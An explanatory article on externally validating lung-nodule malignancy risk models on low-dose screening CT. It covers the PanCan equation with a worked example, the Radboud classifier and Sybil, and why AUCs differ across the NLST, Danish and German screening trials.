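# External validation of lung-nodule malignancy risk models on screening CT

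## Lung nodules, screening CT and what external validation means

Lung-cancer screening means scanning people who feel well but have a high risk of the disease, mostly because they smoke or used to smoke heavily, to find tumours while surgeons can still remove them. The scan is low-dose computed tomography (CT), in which an X-ray tube circles the chest during a single breath-hold and a computer turns the readings into a stack of thin cross-sections. In the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), the average dose was about 1.5 millisieverts, against roughly 8 for an ordinary diagnostic chest CT. The trial enrolled 53,454 people at 33 centres and assigned half to three yearly CT scans and half to three yearly chest X-rays. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011) reports that the death rate from lung cancer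 was 20% lower in the CT group, or one death prevented for every 320 people screened.

The scans mostly show nodules, which are small rounded spots in the lung up to 30 mm across. Radiologists call anything larger a mass. Most nodules are solid, some are hazy (non-solid), and a few have a solid core inside a hazy patch (part-solid). Nodules are common and usually tiny. *LUCQUE* (Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,678 first scans from the screening programme in Québec, on which a radiologist outlined 1,776 nodules. Their median volume was 89 cubic millimetres, about that of a ball 5.5 mm across.

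Few nodules are cancer, and a nodule risk model estimates the probability that a given nodule is malignant. The best known is the PanCan model, also called the Brock model, an equation published in 2013 that uses a few facts about the nodule and the patient. Newer deep-learning classifiers are neural networks that compute a risk directly from the CT image data. Both kinds of model are developed on one group of patients, the development cohort, but clinics want to use them on other people. External validation tests how well a model works on patients outside its development cohort.

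### Why most positive scans are false alarms

In the NLST, a CT scan counted as positive if it showed any noncalcified nodule of at least 4 mm. Over three rounds, 18,146 scans were positive. Doctors confirmed lung cancer after 649 of them, so the other 17,497 (96.4%) were false positives. In the CT group, 39.1% of people had at least one positive scan. The trial's researchers thought most of the false positives came from lymph nodes inside the lung or granulomas, which are small lumps of inflamed tissue, because the nodules stayed the same size on repeat scans.

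The 4 mm cut-off explains much of this. Church, Black and colleagues (2013) broke down the first round by nodule size in *Results of initial low-dose computed tomographic screening for lung cancer*. Cancer was present in 0.5% of people whose nodule measured 4 to 6 mm and 41.3% of those whose nodule was larger than 30 mm. The trial's rule classed both groups as "positive", though their risks differed about eightyfold.

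The 96.4% is the share of positive scans that turned out not to be cancer, not the share of healthy people who had a false alarm. Of all CT scans in the trial, 23.3% were false positives. The National Cancer Institute's *Lung Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* gives the matching figure as 10.4% for NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian trial that judged nodules by volume. Many current programmes use Lung-RADS, a set of categories from the American College of Radiology, and flag fewer people. In the Québec data, 258 of the 1,678 first scans (15%) fell into category 3 or higher, which calls for follow-up before the next yearly scan, compared with 27.3% flagged in the NLST's first round. Some of that gap may come from differences in the people scanned rather than from the rule.

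### What a risk estimate is for

After a positive scan, a doctor has roughly four options. The patient can wait for the next routine scan, usually a year away, or come back sooner, say after three months, to see whether the nodule has grown. The patient can have a positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which tracks an injected radioactive sugar that many tumours take up quickly. Or a doctor can take a tissue sample with a needle, with a bronchoscope (a tube passed down the windpipe) or in an operation. Waiting may harm the patient, but only if the nodule is malignant. A tissue sample usually shows whether it is, but taking one can injure the patient.

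In the NLST, about half of the positive CT scans with complete records led to another chest CT, 8.3% to PET and 4.0% to surgery. Of the 17,053 positive scans that did not end in a cancer diagnosis, 457 led to an invasive procedure: 164 operations, 227 bronchoscopies and 66 needle biopsies. Complications followed 44 of these. This is rare among 17,053 scans, but these patients faced the risks of a procedure that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

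Risk estimates help clinicians sort nodules before committing to a procedure, and they matter most for nodules of intermediate risk. Clinicians can leave a smooth 4 mm nodule alone without one. The review *Pulmonary nodules* likewise suggests that software for estimating malignancy is most plausibly useful for intermediate-risk nodules, where clinicians and guidelines differ over what to do next. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) describes one such use in the International Lung Screening Trial, whose protocol has patients with a PanCan score of 6% or more return after three months instead of one or two years.

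### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value, AUC and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer who test positive, which was 270 of 288 (93.8%) in the first CT round of the NLST. Specificity is the share of people without cancer who test negative, here 19,043 of 25,954 (73.4%). Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive test who have cancer, here 270 of 7,181 (3.8%).

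The test caught 94% of cancers, but 96 of every 100 positive results were wrong because only 1.1% of the people scanned had cancer. It correctly flagged 270 people with cancer and wrongly flagged 6,911 without it, about a quarter of everyone who was cancer-free. If a test with the same sensitivity and specificity were used on 1,000 people of whom 100 had cancer, it would flag 94 of those 100 and 239 of the other 900, giving a positive predictive value of 28%. The value is higher only because the prevalence, the share of the group that has cancer, is higher. A positive predictive value measured in one population therefore can't be applied to another with a different prevalence.

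A risk model gives each nodule a predicted risk of malignancy. Calculating the model's sensitivity and specificity requires a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a patient goes for earlier follow-up or further tests, and both values depend on the threshold chosen. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen malignant nodule scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. For example, suppose two malignant nodules score 30% and 8%, and four benign ones score 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The malignant nodule scores higher in seven of the eight malignant-benign pairs, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

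Researchers call this ranking ability discrimination. It does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Dividing all six scores by ten would leave the AUC at 0.875, although the model would then rate the most suspicious nodule at 3%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed cancer rates. If a model scores 200 nodules at 10% each, about 20 should turn out to be cancer. If only 8 do, the true rate is 4% and the model overstates the risk two and a half times. A rule that recalls everyone above 6% would then bring all 200 patients back early, when at 4% none of them should be recalled. A model can have good discrimination and bad calibration, and studies have often checked only discrimination. *External validation and recalibration of the Brock model* (Winter, Aberle and Hsu, 2019) listed ten earlier studies that ran the full PanCan model on outside data.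 All ten reported an AUC, but only four reported any measure of calibration.

### What makes a validation external

External validation means running an unchanged prediction model on patients from a different study, site or setting than those used to develop it. TRIPOD, a widely used reporting guideline, strongly recommends it for all prediction models. Adjusting the equation's intercept or slope so that its predicted risks fit the new patients (recalibration) produces a slightly different model, which needs its own test.

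Three other procedures resemble external validation but address narrower questions. Cross-validation tests a model on the same cohort used to develop it. *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on a model from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers divided 375 patients at random into ten equal groups, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. Each patient was therefore scored by a model fitted without their data. However, all the patients were older male veterans, and Du and colleagues list the lack of external validation among the model's weaknesses.

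A held-out split is simpler. Researchers set aside part of the cohort before fitting the model, then test the model on that part. The Mayo Clinic model, an older equation for single nodules, was fitted on 419 patients and tested on another 210 from the same cohort.

Temporal validation tests a model on a later sample from the same hospital, which can expose changes over time. For example, the Québec programme moved to a new version of Lung-RADS around April 2023. If a model were built on its earlier scans and tested on later ones, radiologists would have read the two sets under different rules. The scans would still come from the same hospitals, largely the same scanners and people from the same region.

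Testing a model on a held-out split can reveal that it has merely memorised its training patients, because it will do badly on new ones. But a random split draws both parts from the same population, so it cannot show how the model performs when the population changes. *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models* (Li, 2025) illustrates this with two parts of the NLST and a separate group from the screening programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

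| | NLST, development part | NLST, held-out part | Vanderbilt programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,436 | 898 | 882 |
| With lung cancer | 17% | 17% | 3% |
| Mean age | 62 | 62 | 65 |
| Current smokers | 49% | 48% | 60% |
| Earlier cancer of any kind | 4.7% | 4.8% | 15% |
| Mean CT slice thickness | 2.1 mm | 2.1 mm | 0.8 mm |

The first two columns are almost the same column. Suppose a classifier had picked up some habit that pays off only on 2 mm slices from scanners of the early 2000s. The held-out part would reward it for that habit. Vanderbilt's thinner slices might not, and there the model would also face five times less cancer. (Li's 17% is itself high for the NLST. Li left out patients without a confirmed outcome; in the trial's whole CT group 1,060 of 26,722 people, or 4%, developed lung cancer.)

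Whether a test is external therefore depends on both the model and the cohort. The NLST is external for the PanCan model, which was developed on a Canadian cohort. It is not external for most deep-learning classifiers, because nearly all of them were trained at least partly on NLST scans, as Li points out. Gaur and colleagues compared two such classifiers on 5,911 NLST scans. They excluded every scan used to train one classifier, used only cross-validation predictions from the other, and correctly called the result internal validation.

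Test scans can also leak into training data. Anyone can obtain the NLST images and several other public collections, and a developer may train on them without keeping track of which scans later appear in a test. To guard against this, Topalis and colleagues built the Québec dataset so that the scans stay on a server. Outside teams send their models to it and receive only aggregated results.

### The cohorts that recur

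Most of the published evidence comes from a small number of screening cohorts. Their entry rules usually measure smoking in pack-years, where one pack-year is a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year. The table describes the average participant in the Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian trials, using data from the systematic review *Effects of low dose computed tomography (LDCT) on lung cancer screening*. The Italian total is the trial size given in *Progress and prospects of early detection in lung cancer* minus the unscreened control group.

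| Cohort | Country | Years | Entry rule or average participant | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanCan study | Canada | 2008–2010 | Age 50–75, current or former smokers | 2,537, of whom 1,871 had nodules |
| NLST | United States | 2002–2007 | Age 55–74, at least 30 pack-years, smoking now or within past 15 years | 26,722 assigned to CT |
| DLCST | Denmark | from 2004 | Mean age 58, mean 36 pack-years | 2,052 assigned to CT |
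| MILD | Italy | from 2005 | Mean age 57, mean 38 pack-years | 2,376 assigned to CT |
| NELSON | Netherlands and Belgium | from 2003 | Mean age 58, mean 38 pack-years | 6,583 men assigned to CT, plus a smaller group of women |
| LUSI | Germany | 2007–2016 | Age 50–69, at least 25 years of heavy smoking, smoking now or within past 10 years | 2,029 assigned to CT |
| Vanderbilt programme | United States | 2015–2018 | American Cancer Society screening criteria | 882 in Li's sample |
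| Duke programme | United States | 2015–2021 | Patients in the Duke health system's routine screening | 1,613 in the public dataset |

The last column makes some of these cohorts look more informative than they are, because the precision of a validation depends mainly on how many cancers it contains. Winter and colleagues cite a target of at least 200. The NLST's first round meets that target, with 222 malignant nodules in their analysis. *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules* (González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues, 2020) used 2,883 nodules from LUSI's first round, of which 32 were malignant. Vanderbilt's sample contains 24 patients with cancer, so a handful of misranked cases can change its AUC noticeably.

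Prevalence varies just as widely. Cancer made up 1.1% of the first-round nodules in LUSI and 2.8% in the NLST. *NodMAISI* (2025), a paper on synthetic CT images, reports 10.7% in the Duke data, or 264 of 2,478 nodules. The Duke nodules are also bigger, averaging 12.3 mm against 6.9 mm in the NLST's first round. The Duke annotators worked partly from radiology reports, which probably tilted the collection towards nodules that a radiologist had thought worth describing.

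## How the PanCan equation and deep-learning classifiers produce a risk score

The PanCan model is an equation, short enough to work out on a pocket calculator, that converts nine facts about the patient and the nodule into a probability. Deep-learning classifiers instead combine the brightness values in the CT image using millions of weights, which are set during training by repeatedly correcting the classifier's errors. Two of these classifiers, the Radboud nodule classifier and Sybil, were trained on NLST scans. The three models estimate somewhat different risks, so comparing their AUCs directly can be misleading.

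### Building the PanCan model

McWilliams and colleagues published the PanCan model in 2013. They built it from the baseline scans of the 1,871 PanCan participants who had nodules, 7,008 nodules in all, and they knew which nodules later proved malignant. Du and colleagues note that the study excluded anyone with a previous tumour. Most of the nodules were small, with a mean size of 4.1 mm and a range of 1 to 86 mm. About 5.5% of these participants, or roughly 100 people, had lung cancer.

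The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for turning several facts into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each fact gets a weight, and the weighted facts add up to an index, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Because the index is a logarithm, adding to it multiplies the odds, so a fact with a weight of 0.69 doubles them whatever the other facts are. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed outcomes most likely.

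McWilliams and colleagues started with factors that earlier research had linked to lung cancer and nodule features visible on the scan. According to Gaur and colleagues, the short version of the model kept only factors with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce an association that strong less than 5% of the time. The long version used a cutoff of 0.25, which allowed it to include established risk factors, such as emphysema (lung tissue destroyed by smoking), for which 100 cancers gave only weak evidence. The team fitted both versions with and without spiculation, the fine spikes that radiate from the edge of some nodules.

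| Version | Facts it uses |
|---|---|
| 1a | Sex, nodule size, whether the nodule is in an upper lobe |
| 1b | The same, plus spiculation |
| 2a | Sex, nodule size, upper lobe, age, family history of lung cancer, emphysema, nodule type, number of nodules |
| 2b | The same as 2a, plus spiculation |

The British Thoracic Society recommends version 2b, and Winter and colleagues and Gaur and colleagues tested the same version. The society offers the model online as the *PN Risk Calculator*, whose terms of use forbid basing medical decisions on the result. Two later versions, PanCan-MD and PanCan-VOL, measure nodule size by mean diameter and volume, respectively, and González Maldonado and colleagues included both in their German study.

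McWilliams and colleagues also tested the model on 1,090 people with 5,021 nodules from British Columbia, who had taken part in cancer-prevention drug trials, and found AUCs above 0.90. Winter and colleagues quote 0.942 as the published AUC of the full model (95% confidence interval 0.909 to 0.967), and Du and colleagues list 0.938 for the version with four predictors. This was an external validation, but a small one under favorable conditions. Only 3.7% of the participants, about 40 people, had cancer, and the team that built the model ran the test on another Canadian cohort.

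### The equation and one patient

The table gives the full 2b equation and applies it to a 62-year-old woman with emphysema, no family history of lung cancer and four nodules. The nodule being scored is solid, smooth, 8 mm across and in an upper lobe.

| Fact | Term in the equation | Her value | Adds to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −6.7892 | | −6.7892 |
| Age | 0.0287 × (age − 62) | 62 | 0 |
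| Sex | 0.6011 if female | female | 0.6011 |
| Family history of lung cancer | 0.2961 if yes | no | 0 |
| Emphysema | 0.2953 if yes | yes | 0.2953 |
| Nodule type | 0.3770 if part-solid, −0.1276 if non-solid, 0 if solid | solid | 0 |
| Location | 0.6581 if in an upper lobe | upper lobe | 0.6581 |
| Number of nodules | −0.0824 × (number − 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Spiculation | 0.7729 if yes | no | 0 |
| Size | −5.3854 × ((diameter in mm / 10)^−0.5 − 1.58113883) | 8 mm | 2.4940 |
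| **Index** | | | **−2.74** |

The risk is e^index / (1 + e^index). Her index is −2.74 and e^−2.74 is 0.0645, so her risk is 0.0645 / 1.0645, or 6.1%. This is just above the 6% threshold at which the International Lung Screening Trial calls patients back after three months. The figure depends on the PanCan cohort, though, and the simplest adjustment that Winter and colleagues made to fit the equation to the NLST would lower it to below 4%.

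The equation expresses age, nodule count and nodule size relative to typical values of 62 years, four nodules and 4 mm. The constant alone therefore determines the risk from a smooth, solid 4 mm nodule outside the upper lobes in a 62-year-old man with four nodules and no emphysema or family history of lung cancer. That risk is 0.11%, or about 1 in 900.

The weights are easiest to read as multipliers of the odds of cancer. Being female multiplies the odds by 1.8, an upper-lobe position by 1.9 and spiculation by 2.2. Emphysema, a family history or ten more years of age each multiply them by about 1.3. Every additional nodule lowers the odds for each nodule by about 8%, probably because multiple nodules are more often caused by an old infection than by several tumours. The weight for spiculation is based on few examples, since readers saw it in only 197 of the 7,008 nodules.

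Nodule size affects the risk most. Because the size term uses an inverse square root, each doubling in diameter raises the odds by a smaller factor than the one before. Growth from 4 to 8 mm multiplies the odds by 12, and growth from 8 to 16 mm multiplies them by 6. The woman's risk would be 0.5% if her nodule measured 4 mm, 10.9% at 10 mm and 37% at 20 mm.

Several publications have printed this term wrongly. Winter and colleagues' paper has a plus before 1.58113883 in the running text but the correct minus in a table note. The sign must be a minus because the term equals zero at 4 mm, and (4/10)^−0.5 is 1.58113883. With a plus, the woman's risk would be about 3 in a billion. Calculating the AUC would not reveal the error, because the wrong sign lowers every nodule's index by 17.03. Winter and colleagues evidently used the minus in their calculations, because the risks they report for the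 NLST nodules average 4%.

Du and colleagues print version 1b with the plain diameter in millimetres, which would give a large nodule a lower risk score than a small one. Medical Algorithms, an online collection of clinical formulas, has the right sign in version 2a but tells users to subtract 4 mm from the diameter first. An 8 mm nodule would then get the score of a 4 mm nodule, and a 4 mm nodule would cause a division by zero. Anyone who programs the equation for a validation study should check it against a worked case before scoring nodules.

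The result also depends on the version of the equation. With the size term corrected, the same woman has a risk of 5.8% under version 1b, 7.2% under 2a and 6.1% under 2b. Version 2a gives the highest figure because it does not include spiculation, so the smooth edge of her nodule does not lower her score. The differences are small, but 6% is the threshold for earlier follow-up, so she would wait at least a year for her next scan under 1b and return in three months under 2b.

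No version of the PanCan equation includes smoking. Everyone in the PanCan study had smoked, so whether a person had ever smoked could not help predict their risk. The equation therefore gives a person who has never smoked the same risk as an otherwise similar smoker. It also has no term for growth. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the rules of the Australian national screening programme, therefore reserves the model for baseline scans. If an earlier scan exists, a radiologist can see whether the nodule has changed, and a score that ignores this is misleading for a nodule that has doubled in size.

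The PanCan equation's risk score does not cover a precisely defined period. The Australian document describes it as the probability of a lung cancer diagnosis within two and four years. Participants in the PanCan study were followed for between 2.1 and 4.3 years, and ordinary logistic regression cannot account for the difference. If a nodule was found to be cancer in the third year, the researchers counted it as cancer if they were still following the participant and as benign if they had stopped.

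### The Radboud nodule classifier

Kiran Venkadesh, Colin Jacobs and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands described their classifier in *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021). Like the PanCan equation, it estimates risk for one nodule on one scan, but it uses the image instead of a list of facts about the patient and nodule. It was developed on 16,077 nodules from NLST scans made between 2002 and 2004, of which 1,249 (7.8%) were malignant. A nodule counted as malignant if a tissue sample showed cancer, and as benign if a sample or at least two years of further scans showed no sign of it.

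Someone has to mark the position of each nodule, because the classifier does not search for them. An expert radiologist and two trained medical students did this for the NLST scans. The software then cuts out a 50 mm cube of the scan centred on the mark. An 8 mm nodule fills about 0.2% of that cube, so nearly all of the network's input is surrounding lung, blood vessels and sometimes chest wall.

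Two convolutional neural networks process the block. Each slides small filters over the image to detect simple patterns such as edges, combines those patterns into larger ones in later layers, and produces a score in the last layer. The first network extracts features from nine flat views of the block and merges them. Because the views are flat, it can use a design that engineers developed for ordinary photographs. The second network processes the block as a solid volume, so it can use shapes that only show up in three dimensions.

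Training compares each score with the known outcome and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, which rises steeply for confident mistakes. The penalty is 0.69 for a cancer scored at 50% and 4.6 for one scored at 1%. Venkadesh and colleagues trained ten copies of each network through ten-fold cross-validation, and the final score is the average of the 20 models' scores. Averaging smooths out quirks that a single network picks up from its particular share of the nodules.

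The last step rescales the average by Platt's method, a logistic regression with two adjustable parameters and the raw score as its only input. This can stretch or shift the scores but not reorder them, so only the calibration changes. The developers' fact sheet on Grand Challenge, *Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Prediction*, shows that the software returns both the raw and the rescaled scores. A validation study that reports calibration therefore needs to state which score it used.

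The classifier had an AUC of 0.91 in cross-validation on the NLST nodules. In the Danish screening trial its AUC was 0.93, slightly higher than the PanCan model's 0.90. The two models can still score the same nodule very differently. Healthcare in Europe's *Lung cancer screening* reproduces the developers' image of a 9.7 mm nodule in a 74-year-old man, which turned out to be a squamous cell carcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. The network gave it a 32.3% risk of malignancy, and the PanCan model gave it 3.2%.

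The equation gives exactly 3.2% to a man of that age with four nodules, no emphysema, no family history and a smooth, solid nodule outside the upper lobes. Other combinations come close, and the picture's caption does not specify which one applied. Few of the factors on the PanCan list can have raised a score that low, so the network presumably used something in the image that the list does not include. The developers picked this case to illustrate their network's advantage, so it is not evidence of how often the equation is more accurate. According to the fact sheet, the network gives no rationale for its score, so no one can look up what determined it.

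Like the PanCan model, the classifier uses a single scan. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, it suits baseline scans, whereas at later rounds the change since the previous scan also matters. The classifier receives no patient information, such as age or family history, and emphysema can influence the score only if some of it lies within the block.

### Sybil

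*Sybil* (Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2023) describes a model designed to predict a person's future lung cancer from one low-dose scan, without clinical data or a reader to mark nodules. When the scanner has produced several image stacks, the software picks the one with the thinnest slices (*Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*). A three-dimensional convolutional network then converts the image of the whole chest into a grid of features.

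The model condenses that grid into one result in two ways. One keeps the highest value of each feature anywhere in the scan, so the surrounding healthy lung does not average away a small suspicious spot. The other, an attention layer, learns how much weight to give each slice and region and takes a weighted sum. The training loss favoured correct predictions for each of the six years, and two further terms trained the attention layer to concentrate on the lung with the cancer and on the boxes that annotators had drawn around tumours. Sybil therefore needed human annotations for training but does not need them to score a new scan. Gaur and colleagues list 26,182 training scans, while *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 28,000.

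Sybil's output is six cumulative risks, for a diagnosis within one year, within two years and so on up to six. Sobieski and colleagues write the structure as

y_i = y_0 + O_1 + O_2 + … + O_i,

where y_0 is a base risk, y_i is the risk by year i and no increment O may be negative. The risk can therefore never fall from one year to the next, as it should not, since anyone with a diagnosis by year two also has one by year three. Five separately trained copies of the model each produce a result, and the software averages them. It then applies isotonic regression, which replaces each score with a value from a rising staircase fitted to observed outcomes. Platt's method assumes a smooth curve of a fixed shape, and the staircase can follow whatever shape the data have, at the price of needing more of them.

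Sobieski and colleagues found that Sybil's base risk correlates almost perfectly with its six yearly risks, so the model ranks patients in nearly the same order whichever year is used. Its AUC on held-out NLST scans nevertheless falls from 0.92 at one year to 0.86 at two and 0.75 at six, according to Mass General's *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk*. It falls because the later years add cancers that were small or absent at the time of the scan.

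Sobieski and colleagues also tested what drives the base risk. They trained an image generator to replace a nodule with healthy-looking lung. Two radiologists who examined 40 small blocks of tissue, half of them real, could not reliably tell real from generated (57% correct). For a scan with three nodules, the researchers could then create all eight combinations of nodules present and removed, run Sybil on each and see how the score changed. On the log-odds scale, the sum of a background value for that patient, a contribution from each nodule and a correction for each pair of nodules closely approximated the score.

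Although Sybil assigns a risk to a person, it behaves much like a nodule classifier that finds its own nodules. The same experiments revealed weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. Sybil's score changed in response to image artefacts with no medical meaning, and the effect of a nodule inserted into a scan depended on how far it was from the centre.

A model that takes only the scan as input can still use clinical information in its score. According to Gaur and colleagues, Mikhael and colleagues showed that their model, Sybil, could recover a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status from the scan. The PanCan model gives sex a published weight, which readers can dispute. If Sybil uses sex, the weight is somewhere inside the network, where it is harder to examine.

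Newer models work in much the same way. *LungEvaty* (2025) replaces the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It learns from the whole lung without boxes drawn around tumours, which makes it much cheaper to train on new screening data. On Sybil's own NLST test scans, it predicted cancer better than Sybil at every interval from one to six years.

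### Which comparisons are fair

| | PanCan model (2b) | Radboud classifier | Sybil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | One nodule | One nodule | One scan |
| What the score predicts | Cancer in that nodule within about two to four years | Cancer in that nodule at the time of the scan | Any lung cancer within one to six years |
| What a reader supplies | Nodule's position, size, type and edge, number of nodules, emphysema | Nodule's position | Nothing |
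| What the patient supplies | Age, sex, family history | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scan without nodules | No score | No score | Score |

Gaur and colleagues compared the three models on whole scans because Sybil does not score individual nodules. For the PanCan model and the Radboud classifier, they used each model's highest nodule score in the scan. For Sybil, they used the one-year risk as the closest match to a current diagnosis.

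The highest nodule score is a reasonable approximation of the patient's risk, but it leaves out the risk from the other nodules. Suppose the other three nodules of the patient in the worked example are smooth, solid, 4 mm across and in the lower lobes. Each has a PanCan risk of 0.3%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the four nodules is malignant is 6.8%, compared with a highest score of 6.1%. With two nodules at 6.1% each, the chance would be 11.8%, but the highest score would still be 6.1%. The difference has little effect on ranking when one nodule accounts for most of the risk, but it matters more for calibration in patients with several suspicious nodules.

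Sybil's one-year AUC of 0.92 and the Radboud classifier's 0.91 are not directly comparable, because Sybil scores everyone, including people with clear lungs, while the Radboud classifier was tested only on nodules. Most people in the first CT round of the NLST had no nodule large enough to count as positive, and a clear scan is easy to rank below one with a tumour, so the classifier's task was harder. A fair comparison tests both models on the same scans, as Gaur and colleagues did.

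The same score also means different things in different models. In that comparison, the threshold that caught 90% of the cancers was 4.9% for the Radboud classifier, 1.5% for the PanCan model and 0.3% for Sybil. A rule such as "recall everyone above 6%" therefore can't be used unchanged with a different model.

The models also differ in how much they rely on a human reader. The PanCan equation uses a reader's measurement of the nodule and judgement of its edge, so a validation study tests the reader as well as the equation. The Radboud classifier needs a reader only to locate the nodule, but if an expert has marked every nodule in the test set, the result leaves out the cancers that a busy radiologist would have overlooked. Sybil uses no reader input, so any tumour it misses lowers its measured performance.

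Finally, the test scans may not suit the model. Gaur and colleagues used 5,911 scans from 3,492 people. Each person has only one baseline scan, so at least 2,419 of the scans (41%) were from later rounds. The PanCan model was at a disadvantage on those because McWilliams and colleagues built it for baseline scans only.

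## Whether the models still rank nodules correctly in other screening trials

The PanCan model ranked nodules well in the Danish, American and German screening trials, but its AUC ranged from 0.834 to 0.963 even though the equation was the same each time. Deep-learning classifiers trained on the NLST have ranked nodules about as well in some other cohorts as in the NLST, and considerably worse in others. In many of these tests the ranking is based mostly on nodule size, so the AUC depends heavily on how much the cancers in a test set differ in size from the benign nodules.

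### The PanCan model in the Danish trial

McWilliams and colleagues tested their own models in British Columbia, where the full model without spiculation had an AUC of 0.970, according to AuntMinnie's *Vancouver lung cancer predictor works in NLST*, a news report from a 2016 radiology conference. That is higher than the full model's AUC of 0.942 on the PanCan data used to build it. Models seldom do better on new patients than on the patients used to build them, so the British Columbia nodules were probably easier to rank.

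In 2015, researchers tested the equation on nodules from the Danish Lung Cancer Screening Trial (DLCST). They scored each nodule on the first scan that showed it, in any of the trial's five yearly rounds. Removing 233 nodules with a benign pattern of calcification left 1,152 nodules in 718 people, 66 of whom had lung cancer. The full model (2b) had an AUC of 0.834 and the short one (1b) had 0.826.

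Winter and colleagues list the Danish study among the few validations with enough cancers, and report that it had 233. But 233 is the number of calcified nodules the Danish team excluded. The study actually had about a third of the 200 cancers that Winter and colleagues recommend.

The lower Danish AUC has several possible causes. According to van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues (2017), in *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs*, such results depend on how many tiny nodules the readers marked, how common cancer was and who took part. Prevalence alone can't change an AUC, but it usually changes along with the mix of nodules. The Danish team attributed the lower AUC to the difference in tiny nodules. Readers in the PanCan study recorded nodules of 1 to 2 mm, which are almost never malignant and so are easy to rank below a cancer. The Danish trial recorded nothing under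 3 mm, and its benign nodules were on average almost 3 mm larger than those in PanCan.

In the Danish trial, ranking nodules by diameter alone gave an AUC of 0.829, and the other eight variables in the PanCan model added only 0.005. Some of those variables' weights fit the Danish participants poorly. Being female multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.8 in the PanCan model, but it halved them in the Danish data. A family history of lung cancer multiplied the odds by 2.6 in Denmark and by only 1.3 in Canada. When the Danish researchers re-estimated all the weights, the AUC rose to 0.870, but they measured it on the same nodules they had used for the fitting, which inflates the result. They proposed dropping sex from the model, but acknowledged that its reversed effect could be due to chance, because the PanCan study had only 102 malignant nodules and the Danish trial had even fewer.

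Two years later the same equation had an AUC of 0.932 on scans from the same trial. Van Riel and colleagues compared 62 cancers with 120 benign nodules picked at random from baseline scans. They included two kinds of nodule that the 2015 team had left out, and gave both a risk of zero: completely calcified nodules, and small smooth ones against the fissures between the lobes, which are normally lymph nodes. Up to 33 of the 120 benign nodules therefore ranked below every cancer automatically. Excluding all 33 would lower the AUC to about 0.91.

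The rest of the gap probably comes from when the benign nodules appeared. The 2015 study included benign nodules first seen in later rounds, and in the German trial such nodules were larger (median 5.9 mm) than those seen at baseline (4.3 mm). Larger benign nodules are harder to tell from cancers by size. Diameter alone scored 0.918 in the 2017 comparison, so the rest of the equation also added little there.

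### The PanCan model in the NLST

The highest AUC outside Canada comes from the American trial. In *The Vancouver Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Model*, White, Dharaiya and colleagues ran the full PanCan equation, also called the Vancouver model, on 4,431 nodules from the first CT round, 116 of them malignant. The AUC was 0.963 (95% confidence interval 0.945 to 0.974). At a threshold of 10%, which the researchers chose because it worked best on these nodules, the model caught 85.3% of the cancers and cleared 93.9% of the benign nodules.

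This result does not fit the Danish explanation well. The NLST recorded only nodules of at least 4 mm, against 3 mm in the Danish trial, so it had no tiny nodules to make the ranking easy. NLST participants also had fewer nodules each than those in the Canadian cohorts and were more likely to have emphysema. Only 8% of the NLST nodules were non-solid, against 20% in the PanCan study.

White and colleagues' exclusions may explain some of the high score. AuntMinnie reports that they could use only 39% of the scans. Because the NLST recorded cancer by person, not by nodule, they dropped patients who had several nodules and no record of which one was malignant. The first round found cancer in 270 people, so more than half of the cancers are missing from the analysis. Those that remain probably come disproportionately from people with a single nodule. The equation scores these people higher because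 each extra nodule lowers the odds.

González Maldonado and colleagues describe the handling of the NLST data differently, saying that White and colleagues and other NLST analysts assumed the cancer was always in the largest nodule. This assumption also favours the model, because size then predicts cancer partly by definition.

Nair and colleagues used much more of the NLST in a 2018 analysis. Winter and colleagues list it with 6,568 participants, 220 of them with cancer, and one year of follow-up. The short follow-up excludes slow-growing cancers diagnosed later, which tend to be small at baseline. The PanCan model's predicted risks agreed acceptably with the cancer rates in the trial, but the Mayo Clinic and Veterans Affairs equations predicted too much cancer.

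Winter and colleagues kept 7,879 first-round nodules, matched cancers to nodules by recorded location, and got an AUC of 0.905. Their confidence interval, 0.882 to 0.928, does not overlap White and colleagues'. Both teams ran the same equation on the first round of the same trial, so the difference must come from which nodules they kept and how they decided which were malignant.

### Eight models on the German nodules

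González Maldonado and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by running eight models on one set of nodules. Four were versions of the PanCan model: 1b, 2b, PanCan-MD (mean diameter) and PanCan-VOL (volume). A fifth came from the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial (UKLS), a pilot that scanned 2,028 people at baseline. The last three were developed using data from hospital patients at the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Peking University People's Hospital.

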